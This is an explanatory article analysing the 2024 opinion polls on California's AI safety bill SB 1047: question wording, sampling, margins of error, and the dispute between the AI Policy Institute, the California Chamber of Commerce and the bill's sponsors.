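# The AI Policy Institute's 2024 polls on California's SB 1047 and the dispute over their wording

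## The bill, the pollster and how to read a poll about a law

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While the bill was pending, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulating AI, published surveys in which most California voters supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a survey that found more opposition than support. Critics objected to AIPI's wording. AIPI then ran a poll with questions written by its director, Daniel Colson, and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill and research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center.

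Any poll question about a law is a summary of that law, so judging these polls starts with what the bill contained.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill would have covered few companies. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that adapted such a model would also have come under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. A start-up that trained a small model, or built a product on someone else's, would have had no developer's duties.

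Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". SB 1047 defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight; or other harms of comparable gravity. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

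The Attorney General could sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August. Nathan Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The amendments removed a proposed new regulatory office, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew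 from five members to nine. They also dropped the penalty of perjury, limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or imminent risk, and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, according to the official record (the announcement that day gave the vote as 49–15). The Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 30–9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*.

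So the date of a poll matters. A question that mentioned a new regulatory office matched the bill as it stood in July but would have been wrong in September. A question about a new state *board* would have been right in both months.

### The camps

In California, a bill's "sponsors" can be outside organisations that promote it alongside the legislator who carries it. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice as SB 1047's sponsors. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill.

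The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of business groups against the bill. It argued that the bill's standards were vague and that developers would be liable for failing to foresee misuse, even when a third party had broken a model's safeguards. It also objected to the Frontier Model Division. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) criticised the bill's basic design. Its partner Anjney Midha (2024) argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that the law should punish people who misuse models rather than regulate the models themselves. Midha expected a fixed computing threshold to cover ever smaller developers as training became cheaper, and thought large companies with many lawyers would cope best. Both texts predate the amendments of 15 August, which resolved the complaints about perjury and the Frontier Model Division but not the objection to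 regulating models at all.

### AIPI and its purpose

Colson, who had earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, launched AIPI in August 2023 with a national YouGov poll. In the launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI was unusually frank about the purpose of its polling. It wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues" and that it would fill that role. Its mission was to channel how Americans felt about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It argued that politicians had a reason to support slowing AI down because a strong majority of voters wanted it. AIPI also conceded that AI had lower salience than other political topics, meaning that it mattered less to voters when they chose a candidate. The same passage appears in *2.5x More Voters Support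 SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI's announcement of the September 2024 poll with Ball.

In October 2023, AIPI ran a California poll with Encode Justice, later one of the bill's sponsors, on SB 294, Wiener's earlier AI proposal. AIPI published the results in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. AIPI now describes itself as an independent research organisation, and Colson separately runs a lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network.

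The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $142,000 to AIPI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The same round recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $50,000 for Encode Justice, so the pollster and two of the bill's three sponsors shared a donor. The grants were for general support, and nothing in the list ties them to the SB 1047 polls. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $1,635,000 for AIPI, more than eleven times the 2024 amount.

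None of this makes AIPI's percentages false. Advocacy groups and trade associations often commission competent polls. But an organisation that polls to persuade can favour its side in what it asks, how it describes the bill and which result it puts in the headline, all without altering the data. The Chamber and the bill's sponsors deserve the same suspicion.

### Samples, weights and margins

An issue poll asks people whether they support a policy, usually after describing it to them. The SB 1047 pollsters found respondents in different ways. David Binder Research (2024), working for the Center for AI Safety, selected Californians by their voting records, screened them for whether they were likely to vote in November, and reached them by phone, email and text message. AIPI (2024) used web panels for its July poll, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online.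 Panels are fast (AIPI gathered 1,000 responses on a single day), but their members are volunteers, who may differ from other people in ways the pollster has not measured.

Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting. If people without degrees make up half of the electorate but a quarter of the sample, the pollster counts each of them more heavily until the proportions match. AIPI weighted its July sample by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", presumably a measure of how readily people take part in surveys. Weighting corrects only for the traits a pollster weights on. If panel members of every education level and party worry about technology more than similar people outside the panel, the weighted result will still overstate public worry.

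A poll's results can also depend on whom it samples. Registered voters are everyone on the rolls, while likely voters are those the pollster expects to vote, and pollsters screen for them differently. For the Chamber poll, Bold Decision (2024) interviewed likely California voters. The YouGov survey in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) sampled registered voters across the United States, most of whom could not vote for or against Newsom in a state election.

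The margin of error is how far chance in drawing the sample is likely to move a result, at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*, so a thousand people give ±3.1 percentage points. Weighting widens the margin because the quirks of heavily weighted respondents count several times. The effective sample size is the size of simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one, and rearranging the formula gives it as (0.98 / margin)². AIPI's July margin of ±5.2 points implies an effective sample size of (0.98 / 0.052)², or about 355 people, from 1,000 respondents.

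| Poll (2024) | Population | Respondents | Stated margin | Effective sample implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Likely California voters | 800 | ±3.5 | about 785 |
| AIPI, 9 July | Californians | 1,000 | ±5.2 | about 355 |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | Likely California voters | 1,005 | ±3.09 | about 1,005 |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | Registered US voters | 1,136 | ±3.1 | about 1,000 |
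| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | Likely California voters | 1,018 | ±3.5 | about 785 |

The margins of error don't show that the Chamber poll was far more precise than AIPI's July poll. Bold Decision's ±3.09 is exactly what the textbook formula gives for 1,005 people with no allowance for weighting, and Binder's ±3.5 likewise fits 800. AIPI's margin is wider mainly because it includes the precision lost to weighting, which the other two leave out. AIPI weighted on the same five variables in July and September, yet its margins imply effective sample sizes that differ by a factor of two. Either the July panel needed much heavier correction or AIPI calculated the margins differently, and it is impossible to tell which from the margins alone.

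Results for subgroups are much less precise than the headline result. A party group that makes up a quarter of an effective sample of 355 amounts to about 89 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

### What the question does to the answer

The margin of error doesn't cover errors caused by wording, which are probably the larger worry for a bill like SB 1047. Few voters are likely to have read its more than twenty pages about computing thresholds and auditors, but people will answer questions about it anyway. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked about repealing a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion. An issue poll does describe the bill, but someone who first hears of it from the interviewer has little else to go on, so their answer is largely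 a reaction to that description.

If a poll describes a bill accurately, the result shows how people respond to the idea of such a law, which legislators may reasonably want to know. It does not show that voters held that view the day before, or that they would keep it after a month of advertisements from both sides. "Most voters support SB 1047" is therefore a stronger claim than "most voters, told that the bill requires safety tests, support it". The result also depends heavily on which facts the pollster chooses. The final bill provided for safety tests, audits, lawsuits and a new state board, and a pollster could write an accurate description using any two of them.

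The answer options also matter. AIPI's launch poll found that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, also from 2023, respondents could say that the pace was fine, and 30% did; 49% said it was too fast. AI Impacts, a research group that collected polls on the subject, listed one by Public First in which 33% wanted to slow AI development and 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace. These surveys differ in other ways too, so the answer options cannot explain the whole gap. Still, readers would get quite different pictures of public opinion depending on which survey they saw.

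For SB 1047, AIPI let respondents answer "not sure", while the Chamber poll reported a "neutral" group. "Not sure" suits a person who lacks the information to decide, while "neutral" suggests a person who has considered the bill and neither supports nor opposes it. Someone who leans weakly towards a bill might choose "support" when the alternative is "not sure", but "neutral" when that is available.

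Question order can also shift results, because what respondents have just read can affect their next answer. In the poll with Ball, AIPI asked for people's view of the bill before asking them to weigh further arguments and lists of prominent supporters and opponents. Support for the bill's side fell from 62% to 54% to 48% across these questions. The questions also differed in content, so the decline does not isolate the effect of order. It does show why an answer given after a series of arguments should not be treated as equivalent to the first answer.

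### Leading questions, message tests and push polls

A leading question steers respondents towards a particular answer through its wording. This is a fault, but a real survey can contain several such questions. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, defines push polls as political telemarketing disguised as research, which aims to persuade large numbers of voters rather than measure opinion. AAPOR (2022) lists the usual signs: one or a few questions, uniformly negative or positive descriptions, a caller who gives no name or a false one, and often many thousands of calls. The Insights Association, a trade body for market research, adds that the calls typically last 30 to 60 seconds.

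Campaigns also run message tests, which are real surveys that try out arguments, including harsh ones, to learn which work. They typically involve 400 to 1,500 interviews and ask more than a few questions, including some about the respondent's background. People regularly confuse them with push polls. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) objected to that label for a Virginia poll of 341 likely voters, which a conservative group had openly commissioned and which included a list of message questions.

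By this definition, none of the SB 1047 surveys was a push poll. A thousand interviews are too few to sway an electorate of California's size, and the organisations behind the surveys published the results under their own names. Web panels do not fit neatly with one of AAPOR's marks of a legitimate survey, a random sample of voters, but AAPOR allows for exceptions to its list. In the dispute over SB 1047, "push poll" was a loose insult for a poll with leading questions. The real complaint was closer to AAPOR's test for message polls, which is whether they contain false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly.

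A split-ballot experiment can measure how far wording moves a result. The pollster randomly gives half of the sample one version of a question and half another. Because the split is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The classic case dates from 1940, when Elmo Roper's organisation asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. Donald Rugg reported the following year that 62% said the country should not "allow" them, but only 46% said it should "forbid" them.

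The method needs a fairly large sample. With 500 people in each half and no weighting, a difference has to exceed about six points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. With AIPI's July effective sample split in two, it has to exceed about ten. Comparing AIPI's results with the Chamber's is a much weaker test of the wording's effect, because the two polls also differed in panel, date and population.

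## Checking AIPI's own polls

AIPI polled Californians about SB 1047 three times before it wrote a questionnaire with Ball. On 9 July 2024 it found 59% in support and 20% opposed. On 4–5 August it found 65% and 25%, and in a poll it released later that month support reached 70%. The July and early August polls each had 1,000 respondents, who answered online in English. The margins of error were ±5.2 points in July, ±4.9 in early August and ±4.2 in late August. Between the first two polls, opposition rose almost as much as support because far fewer people answered "not sure", so the rise in support doesn't by itself show that the bill was winning people over.

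The July poll's wording is the easiest to check because the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) prints all fifteen questions with their results.

### How AIPI described the bill

AIPI first described SB 1047 in one sentence, as a bill that would require companies that develop advanced AI to conduct safety tests and would create liability for developers "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave a short case for the bill and a short case against it. Respondents could answer "support", "oppose" or "not sure".

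The part about safety tests was accurate, but the part about liability made the bill sound milder than it was in July, when it allowed civil penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. The AI company Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of that power, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported, and to drop the Frontier Model Division and the references to perjury. The amendments of 15 August made all three changes, so AIPI's description was more accurate when it released its third poll than when it ran its first.

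AIPI's description also left out the new regulator and the fines, which opponents put at the front of their accounts. In the introduction to its interview with Midha, a16z described a new agency funded by fees and fines on developers, and warned that developers who misled it could be jailed for perjury. AIPI asked about the regulator, the Frontier Model Division, two questions after the description, and 53% supported it while 13% opposed it. That was the lowest support for any of the eight elements AIPI tested. None of the fifteen questions mentioned fines or perjury.

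One omission probably lowered respondents' support for the bill. AIPI told them that opponents expected small developers to suffer most, but not that SB 1047 covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Respondents worried about start-ups couldn't tell from AIPI's description that the bill wouldn't apply to most of them.

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z and a leading critic of SB 1047, tried to summarize the bill plainly in August on Sriram Krishnan and Aarthi Ramamurthy's podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. He said developers with training runs costing more than $100 million would report to a state agency on safety, and would face some liability for catastrophic harm if they had not followed best practices. AIPI's sentence describes the liability in much the same way. The main thing it leaves out is the state agency.

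### The arguments on each side

AIPI treated the two sides fairly in length, giving supporters 47 words and opponents 55. Supporters came first, and the published questionnaire contains no note about rotating the order.

The content is easier to criticise. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons and said California must make sure developers take "appropriate safety precautions", which echoes the "appropriate precautions" in the supposedly neutral description. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies out of the state and hit small and open-source developers hardest. They also accused supporters of "fear mongering".

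That last charge, fear-mongering, is about the supporters' motives, and it gives someone who has just read about biological weapons no reason to think the danger is small. Casado, an opponent, did offer such a reason. He argued that lawmakers should first establish the "marginal risk", meaning what AI lets an attacker do that existing software does not, and that nobody had yet shown any. An opponent drafting the question would surely have preferred this argument to an insult. Casado thought that the people worried about AI catastrophe sincerely believed in it, though other opponents may well have been harsher.

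The phrase's effect on the answers is unknown. It could have made the opponents sound unreasonable, or led some respondents to discount the talk of weapons. AIPI's July results cover only one version of the question, so they cannot separate the two effects.

### The objections and the defence

Direct objections to AIPI's wording from named critics are hard to find. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The Guardian that opponents dismissed the polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or commissioned them. AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" when it announced the September poll, but did not name the critics. Andreessen Horowitz does not appear to have published any critique of AIPI's questions. The question Colson wrote with Ball is the best clue to what a critic wanted changed. It added audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney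 General, and dropped "fear mongering".

The defence of AIPI's question is that it at least gave arguments from both sides. An anonymous Democratic strategist unconnected with the bill told The American Prospect that one could argue about which arguments AIPI should have chosen, but that its question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments". This was a low standard, because the strategist was comparing it with the Chamber's question, which gave only arguments against the bill.

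The defence is also incomplete. Giving both sides' arguments addresses the complaint that AIPI hid the case against the bill, but not the complaint about its description of the bill, which respondents had no reason to doubt because AIPI presented it as fact. If the description leaves out the regulator and the fines, it doesn't show respondents what an opponent's complaint about "red tape" refers to.

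### Liking the idea and wanting the law

Support in the July poll depended heavily on what AIPI asked people to endorse. The last column below excludes "not sure" answers.

| July question | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety measures for advanced AI | 74% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
| SB 1047, after arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
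| Create the Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% | 80% |
| Newsom should sign the bill | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |
| Legislators should vote for the bill | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

The 74% figure is the least informative. AIPI asked about safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", stating a benefit but no drawback, and only one person in twenty objected. Opposition was highest in the poll when AIPI asked about the whole bill and included the opponents' arguments in the question.

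Support was twelve points lower on the question about legislators' votes than on the question about the bill, but opposition was lower too, falling from 20% to 15%, while "not sure" rose from 22% to 38%. Among people who took a side, about three quarters backed the bill each time. The lead was solid, but many respondents who liked the description were not ready to tell their representatives how to vote. A legislator could fairly read the July poll as a three-to-one lead for a yes vote but not a majority, with 47% in favor, 15% against and the rest giving no instruction.

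AIPI asked another question, without a "not sure" option, about whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and 60% chose "just right". Only 47% had said that legislators should vote for it, so at least 13% of the sample called the bill just right without having said that it should pass. Some of them probably picked the middle answer because they had to pick something.

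AIPI's announcement, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, was less careful than the survey. It called the 59% an "overwhelming majority", and Colson spoke of a "decisive public mandate". It described the respondents as California voters, whereas the survey document says only "California respondents". It said support was "even higher" among independents, though their 51% was lower than the 59%, and left out the Republicans' 44%.

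Three other figures in the announcement do not match AIPI's own tables. The announcement reported that 73% of respondents overall and 70% of tech workers supported making companies test large models, but the tables show 67% and 60%. The higher figures are the results for emergency shutdown. It also reported that 60% of tech workers wanted developers held liable for catastrophic harm, but the tables show 73%. Since the liability error understates support, the three look like copying errors rather than spin.

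### How many tech workers?

The announcement's headline relied on a subgroup, respondents who worked in tech. AIPI reported that 64% of them supported the bill and 17% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, repeated the 64% figure in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). After the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that tech workers were "even more likely" than the general public to support the bill.

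AIPI did not publish the number of tech workers, but its crosstabs, the tables that break answers down by group, allow an estimate. AIPI found 71% support for the Frontier Model Division among tech workers, 51% among everyone else and 53% overall. If tech workers make up a share *p* of the weighted sample, then 71*p* + 51(1 − *p*) = 53, so *p* is 10%. Rounding in the tables makes this estimate quite imprecise, but repeating the calculation for the other questions narrows the share to between about 8% and 14%, or 80 to 140 people.

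A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points. If weighting reduced precision as much for this subgroup as for the whole July sample, where 1,000 respondents gave the precision of a simple random sample of about 355, the margin would be about 14 to 18 points. The gap between tech workers and everyone else was six points (64% versus 58%), so the poll cannot show that tech workers were more supportive of the bill than other people.

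Some of the other answers pointed the opposite way. Among tech workers, 60% wanted companies to test large models, compared with 68% of everyone else, and 49% called the bill "just right", compared with 62%. These gaps are also too small to mean much in so small a group. The poll does reliably show that many more tech workers supported the bill than opposed it. But "works in tech" is a much broader category than people who build AI models.

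### Did support grow over the summer?

The margin of error for a change between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Between July and early August, support rose six points, which is within the combined margin of √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points, so chance alone could explain the rise. Between July and late August, support rose eleven points, which exceeds the combined margin of √(5.2² + 4.2²), or about 6.7 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that rise, but the comparison only works if AIPI asked the same question both times. The wording quoted in The American Prospect shows that the opening description was identical, but the arguments that followed it would also have to match.

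Even a rise in support too large to be chance does not necessarily mean that people changed their minds. AIPI published its early August results in *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, which it aimed at Anthropic's proposed amendments. Support had risen six points since July and opposition five, while the share of people without a view had fallen from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support fell from 75% to 72%.

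Support for the bill's separate elements rose similarly, from 74% to 83% for safety measures, 73% to 83% for cybersecurity rules, 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown and 70% to 80% for liability. Californians are unlikely to have warmed to four different provisions by nine or ten points each in under four weeks. More likely, the August panel contained more people willing to give an opinion, or AIPI offered "not sure" differently. These explanations fit less neatly with another result, that agreement with the supporters' arguments rose from 57% to 70% while agreement with the opponents' stayed at 16%.

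These element results are easy to mistake for support for the bill. Lovely's article in The Guardian cited an August poll in which at least 80% of California voters backed the bill's core provisions. That matches AIPI's early August figures for the elements, but 65% of voters in that poll supported the bill as a whole. Two 70% figures are also easy to confuse: the share who agreed with supporters' arguments in early August and the share who supported the bill later that month.

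The Prospect reported the 70% support in the late August poll without the shares opposed or unsure, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether opinion had moved. If "not sure" had stayed near 10%, opposition would have been about 20%, and support among people with a view would have been about 78%, three points higher than in July. Most of the eleven-point rise in overall support would then have come from people who previously had no opinion.

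## Comparing polls that disagree

Four more polls asked about SB 1047 in 2024, and support ranged from 28% to 78%. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, reported the lowest figure. Two of the bill's sponsors paid for the polls with the highest figures, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and YouGov's survey for Economic Security Project Action. Support in the joint poll that AIPI wrote with Ball was between the lowest figure and these two.

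| | Chamber poll | Binder poll | YouGov poll | Joint poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for or promoted it | California Chamber of Commerce (the memo names no client) | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Economic Security Project Action | AIPI |
| Dates (2024) | 9–12 August | 18–22 May | 11–13 September | 13–14 September |
| Sample | 1,005 likely California voters | 800 likely California voters | 1,136 registered US voters | 1,018 likely California voters |
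| What respondents learned about the bill | A new state agency, fines on "small startup companies", jobs leaving the state | Safety tests, safeguards against catastrophe, a role for the Attorney General | Almost the same as Binder's | Safety protocols, audits, a state board, lawsuits by the Attorney General |
| Arguments given | Against only | None against | None against | One from each side |
| Answers offered | Support, oppose, neutral | Full list not published | Support, oppose, not sure | Support, oppose, not sure |
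| Result | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral | 77% support | 78% support, 12% oppose, 10% not sure | 62% support, 25% oppose |

### The Chamber poll

This can fairly be called the Chamber's poll because the Chamber promoted the results and answered for the wording, although the pollster's memo names no client. The poll was not Andreessen Horowitz's. The American Prospect at first suggested that a partner at the firm had seen the data early, then published a correction saying he had not.

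Bold Decision asked about SB 1047 in its fourth question. In the third, it had told respondents that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and had asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. The memo doesn't name the experts. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would be an increase of around 60%.

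Bold Decision then described the bill as creating an agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and as exposing small start-ups to "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such regulations would drive investment and jobs out of California, something respondents had just read about. The question included no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so someone new to SB 1047 wouldn't have learned from it what the bill was for.

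The memo's summary overstated the poll's findings. Rosenblatt wrote that likely voters expressed "great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions printed in the memo asked what effect people expected the bill to have. Bold Decision raised the concern itself, and 46% of respondents then opposed the bill.

### Wiener's charge and the Chamber's reply

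Senator Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question" and told The American Prospect that "it describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the text on financial penalties. It wasn't a push poll in the strict sense, so the remaining dispute is about accuracy, which can be checked against the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as amended on 3 July, the version current while Bold Decision was interviewing.

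The July text would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, which could issue guidance and standards, charge fees and, by 2027, write regulations updating which models the law covered. Saying that it would "determine how AI models can be developed" overstates its power, because developers would only have had to "consider" its guidance.

The fines could also have reached "tens of millions" of dollars. The bill set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, and up to 30% for a later violation, so the maximum was $20 million for a first violation on a $200 million model and $30 million for a repeat violation on a $100 million model. The Chamber had a better case on this point than its critics allowed. The Prospect wrote in its 28 August rebuttal that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. That was a fair account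 of the bill after Wiener's amendments of 15 August, but under the July text a court could impose a penalty for a violation that had hurt nobody.

The July text offers much less support for the phrase "orders from state bureaucrats." The Division could not have ordered a developer to do anything or fined it for refusing. The Attorney General would have had to sue, and a court would have decided whether the developer had broken the law's own requirements.

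The phrase "small startup companies" was the most misleading part. The bill covered developers who trained a model with more than $100 million of computing power, or who did a very large amount of further training on such a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. A start-up with few employees and very rich investors could have qualified, but most respondents surely didn't picture a company like that. The July text mentions start-ups once, in a passage about giving them access to computing power.

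The Chamber could have pointed to one provision. From 2027, the Division would have set the threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the July text attached no minimum cost to that threshold. In principle, the Division could have set it low enough to cover small companies. That is a reasonable worry about what a regulator might do later, but Bold Decision presented it as what the law would do, hedged only by the word "potentially."

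Wiener exaggerated, since the agency and the sums were in the bill. But Davis's defence is weaker. The California Legislature wrote the penalty formula, but it was not the source of Bold Decision's description of who would pay the penalties and why.

### The sponsors' polls

The sponsors' polls have the opposite fault. David Binder Research described a proposal under which companies building the most powerful AI systems would test them for safety before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it didn't. This is a decent summary of the bill's central duty. But it mentions no cost, no new regulator and no reason to object, so respondents could oppose the proposal only by rejecting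 reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

Given that description, 77% of respondents supported the proposal, and 55% of all respondents supported it strongly. Support rose to 82% after the interviewers gave more information about its core provisions. Binder's published summary doesn't include the wording of that information or the share of respondents opposed.

YouGov's version for Economic Security Project Action used nearly the same description, but opened by saying that the California legislature had passed the bill and that the bill could have national impacts. YouGov next asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it. It reported 80% for signing, 20% for rejecting and no "not sure" answers. Support was two points higher than in the previous question, and opposition was eight points higher. If nobody changed sides, the undecided people split four to one against the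 bill once they had to choose.

The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, put the 80% in the headline of its announcement, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The announcement doesn't mention that support fell to 72% later in the same survey, when YouGov told respondents that the bill would also create a publicly owned cloud computing centre, open to companies and academic researchers, and asked again about signing. The share who *strongly* favoured signing dropped from 51% to 39%, and support fell more among Republicans (71% to 59%) than among Democrats (90% to 85%). SB 1047 did include the computing centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts, the centre was Economic Security Project Action's own idea.

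This result helps in judging the other polls because the same people, in the same survey, moved eight points after learning one more true fact about the bill, without hearing a hostile argument.

### The joint poll

AIPI presented the joint poll, whose questions Colson and Ball wrote, as a response to criticism of earlier polling on the bill. Astral Codex Ten called it an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research that people on opposite sides of a question design together so that neither side can dismiss the result.

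Ball does not seem to have published an account of it. AIPI's announcement includes no statement from him, and he didn't mention the poll when he discussed the bill on Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), published five days after the veto. Readers can therefore only infer from the wording who asked for which phrase.

The inference is fairly easy, at least for the arguments. The supporters' argument, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, hardly changed from July. The opponents' new argument was that SB 1047 could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which opponents consider essential for competition and even for safety research. Ball made a very similar argument on the podcast, where he said he could not see how the bill was compatible with open-source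 versions of much more capable future models.

The September wording also presented the opponents' case more favorably. AIPI (2024) had put the supporters' case first in July, but in September it put the opponents' first and gave them 37 words to the supporters' 39. It also described the bill more fully. Supporters had little reason to object to the description's mention of audits, since even Ball thought the bill's auditing provision might be worth keeping. The September question probably helped the supporters by giving the bill's full title, which includes "Safe and Secure Innovation", instead of only its number, as in July.

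AIPI's question still left out important information, including the $100 million threshold, the size of the penalties, and the computing centre, which had reduced support for the bill in YouGov's survey. It also omitted the Chamber's argument about jobs and investment and Ball's other main complaint on the podcast, that nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean for a technology changing this fast. Ball's objections are those of one opponent, and the concentration of power in the AI industry is a rather abstract worry for someone who has just heard of the bill. A question the Chamber had helped write might well have produced a smaller lead.

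The later questions in the joint poll give this some support. When AIPI named prominent people and organisations on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, a lead of 15 points instead of 37. AIPI also changed the arguments in this question, with opponents now warning of burdensome regulation, vague language and harm to start-ups, so the smaller lead can't be attributed to the names alone.

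The party results, however, suggest that the names of supporters and opponents mattered. Among Democrats, the share on the bill's side fell from 68% on the opening question to 61% after more arguments, then to 50% after the names appeared. Among Republicans, it went from 53% to 46% to 47%. The listed opponents included two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, and the listed supporters included Elon Musk. Voters taking cues from politicians they recognise would produce this pattern, but the party subgroups are small, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

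In the joint poll, 47% of respondents also said California should take the lead on AI regulation if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted to leave it to the federal government alone. In the earlier Chamber poll, 51% said AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% said the state level. These findings are compatible, because a person can prefer a national law and still want California to act while Congress does nothing.

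### Is it the wording?

The table below compares the joint poll's 62% with the other results from California. A difference larger than the two polls' combined margin of error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Compared with | Support | Difference from 62% | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 3 points | 6.3 points |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 3 points | 6.0 points |
| AIPI, late August | 70% | 8 points | 5.5 points |
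| Binder, May | 77% | 15 points | 4.9 points |
| Chamber poll, August | 28% | 34 points | 4.7 points |

The joint poll's result is statistically indistinguishable from those of AIPI's July and early August polls. It is lower than the late August result by more than chance would readily explain, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses AIPI's highest result. The three earlier polls average just under 65%, less than three points above the joint poll and well within the margin of error. The bill was still popular in the joint poll, whatever effect Ball's changes had on the answers.

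The gap between AIPI and the Chamber is much larger, and several explanations other than wording do not account for it. Timing is the easiest to dismiss, because the AI Policy Institute finished its early August poll on 5 August, Bold Decision started interviewing four days later, and the bill's text did not change in between. The definition of a voter cannot explain much of the gap either, because the Chamber, Binder and joint polls all sampled likely California voters.

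The "neutral" option is a more plausible explanation, because it can draw in weak supporters. The answer options could account for a good part of the gap in support, but not for the difference in opposition. If all of the Chamber's neutral respondents had really been supporters, support would have been 54%, still eight points below the joint poll, and opposition would still have been 46%, compared with 25% in the joint poll.

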